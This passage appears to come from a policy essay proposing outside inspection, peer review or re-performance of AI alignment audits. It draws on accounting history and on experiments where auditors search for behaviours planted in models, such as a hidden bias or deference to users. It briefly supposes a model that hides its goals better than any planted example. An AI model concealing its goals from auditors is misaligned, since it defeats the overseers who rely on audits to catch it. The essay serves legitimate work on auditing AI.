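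The most serious objection is that auditors and inspectors may share the same blind spots. Deloitte passed Andersen in 2002, probably in part because the two firms worked similarly. AISI built its tests on Petri, the tool that the Slater study used, and had Sonnet 4.5 run the tests on Sonnet 4.5 itself. An inspector trained on the same tools might not question that. Planted behaviours help because whoever planted them knows the answer even if everyone else misses it, but people can plant only flaws they can imagine. Inspection would not catch a model that hides its goals better than any planted example, and an inspector's approval could make a mistaken clean report more convincing. Inspectors should therefore state plainly in their reports that they are judging the evidence, not the model.

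### Inspection, peer review or re-performance first

Evaluators could start reviewing one another's work almost immediately, and they understand that work better than anyone else. But there are so few of them that each would soon be reviewing its own reviewer, as the largest accounting firms did before 2002. Even in the AICPA's much larger peer review programme, reviewers miss many bad audits.

Re-performance would probably find the most. In the AuditBench experiment, an AI investigator using ordinary chat found a planted bias towards animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When the researchers also gave it summaries of Petri's tests, it found the bias in 37 runs and the deference in 41. A second auditor with different tools can therefore catch what the first one missed. But re-performance costs as much as another audit, and the developer has to give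 both auditors equal access while the model still exists. It makes most sense before the release of a model that could do great harm.

Inspecting files requires neither access to the model nor an agreed way of testing it, so it is the best of the three to start with. A small body paid by neither the developers nor the evaluators could read every published alignment audit, grade a sample of the transcripts itself, and once a year send each evaluator a model with a planted behaviour. It would need the developers' consent for the first two, because most evaluators work under confidential contracts. A developer could consent by adding a clause to its next contract that lets an outside inspector read the file.
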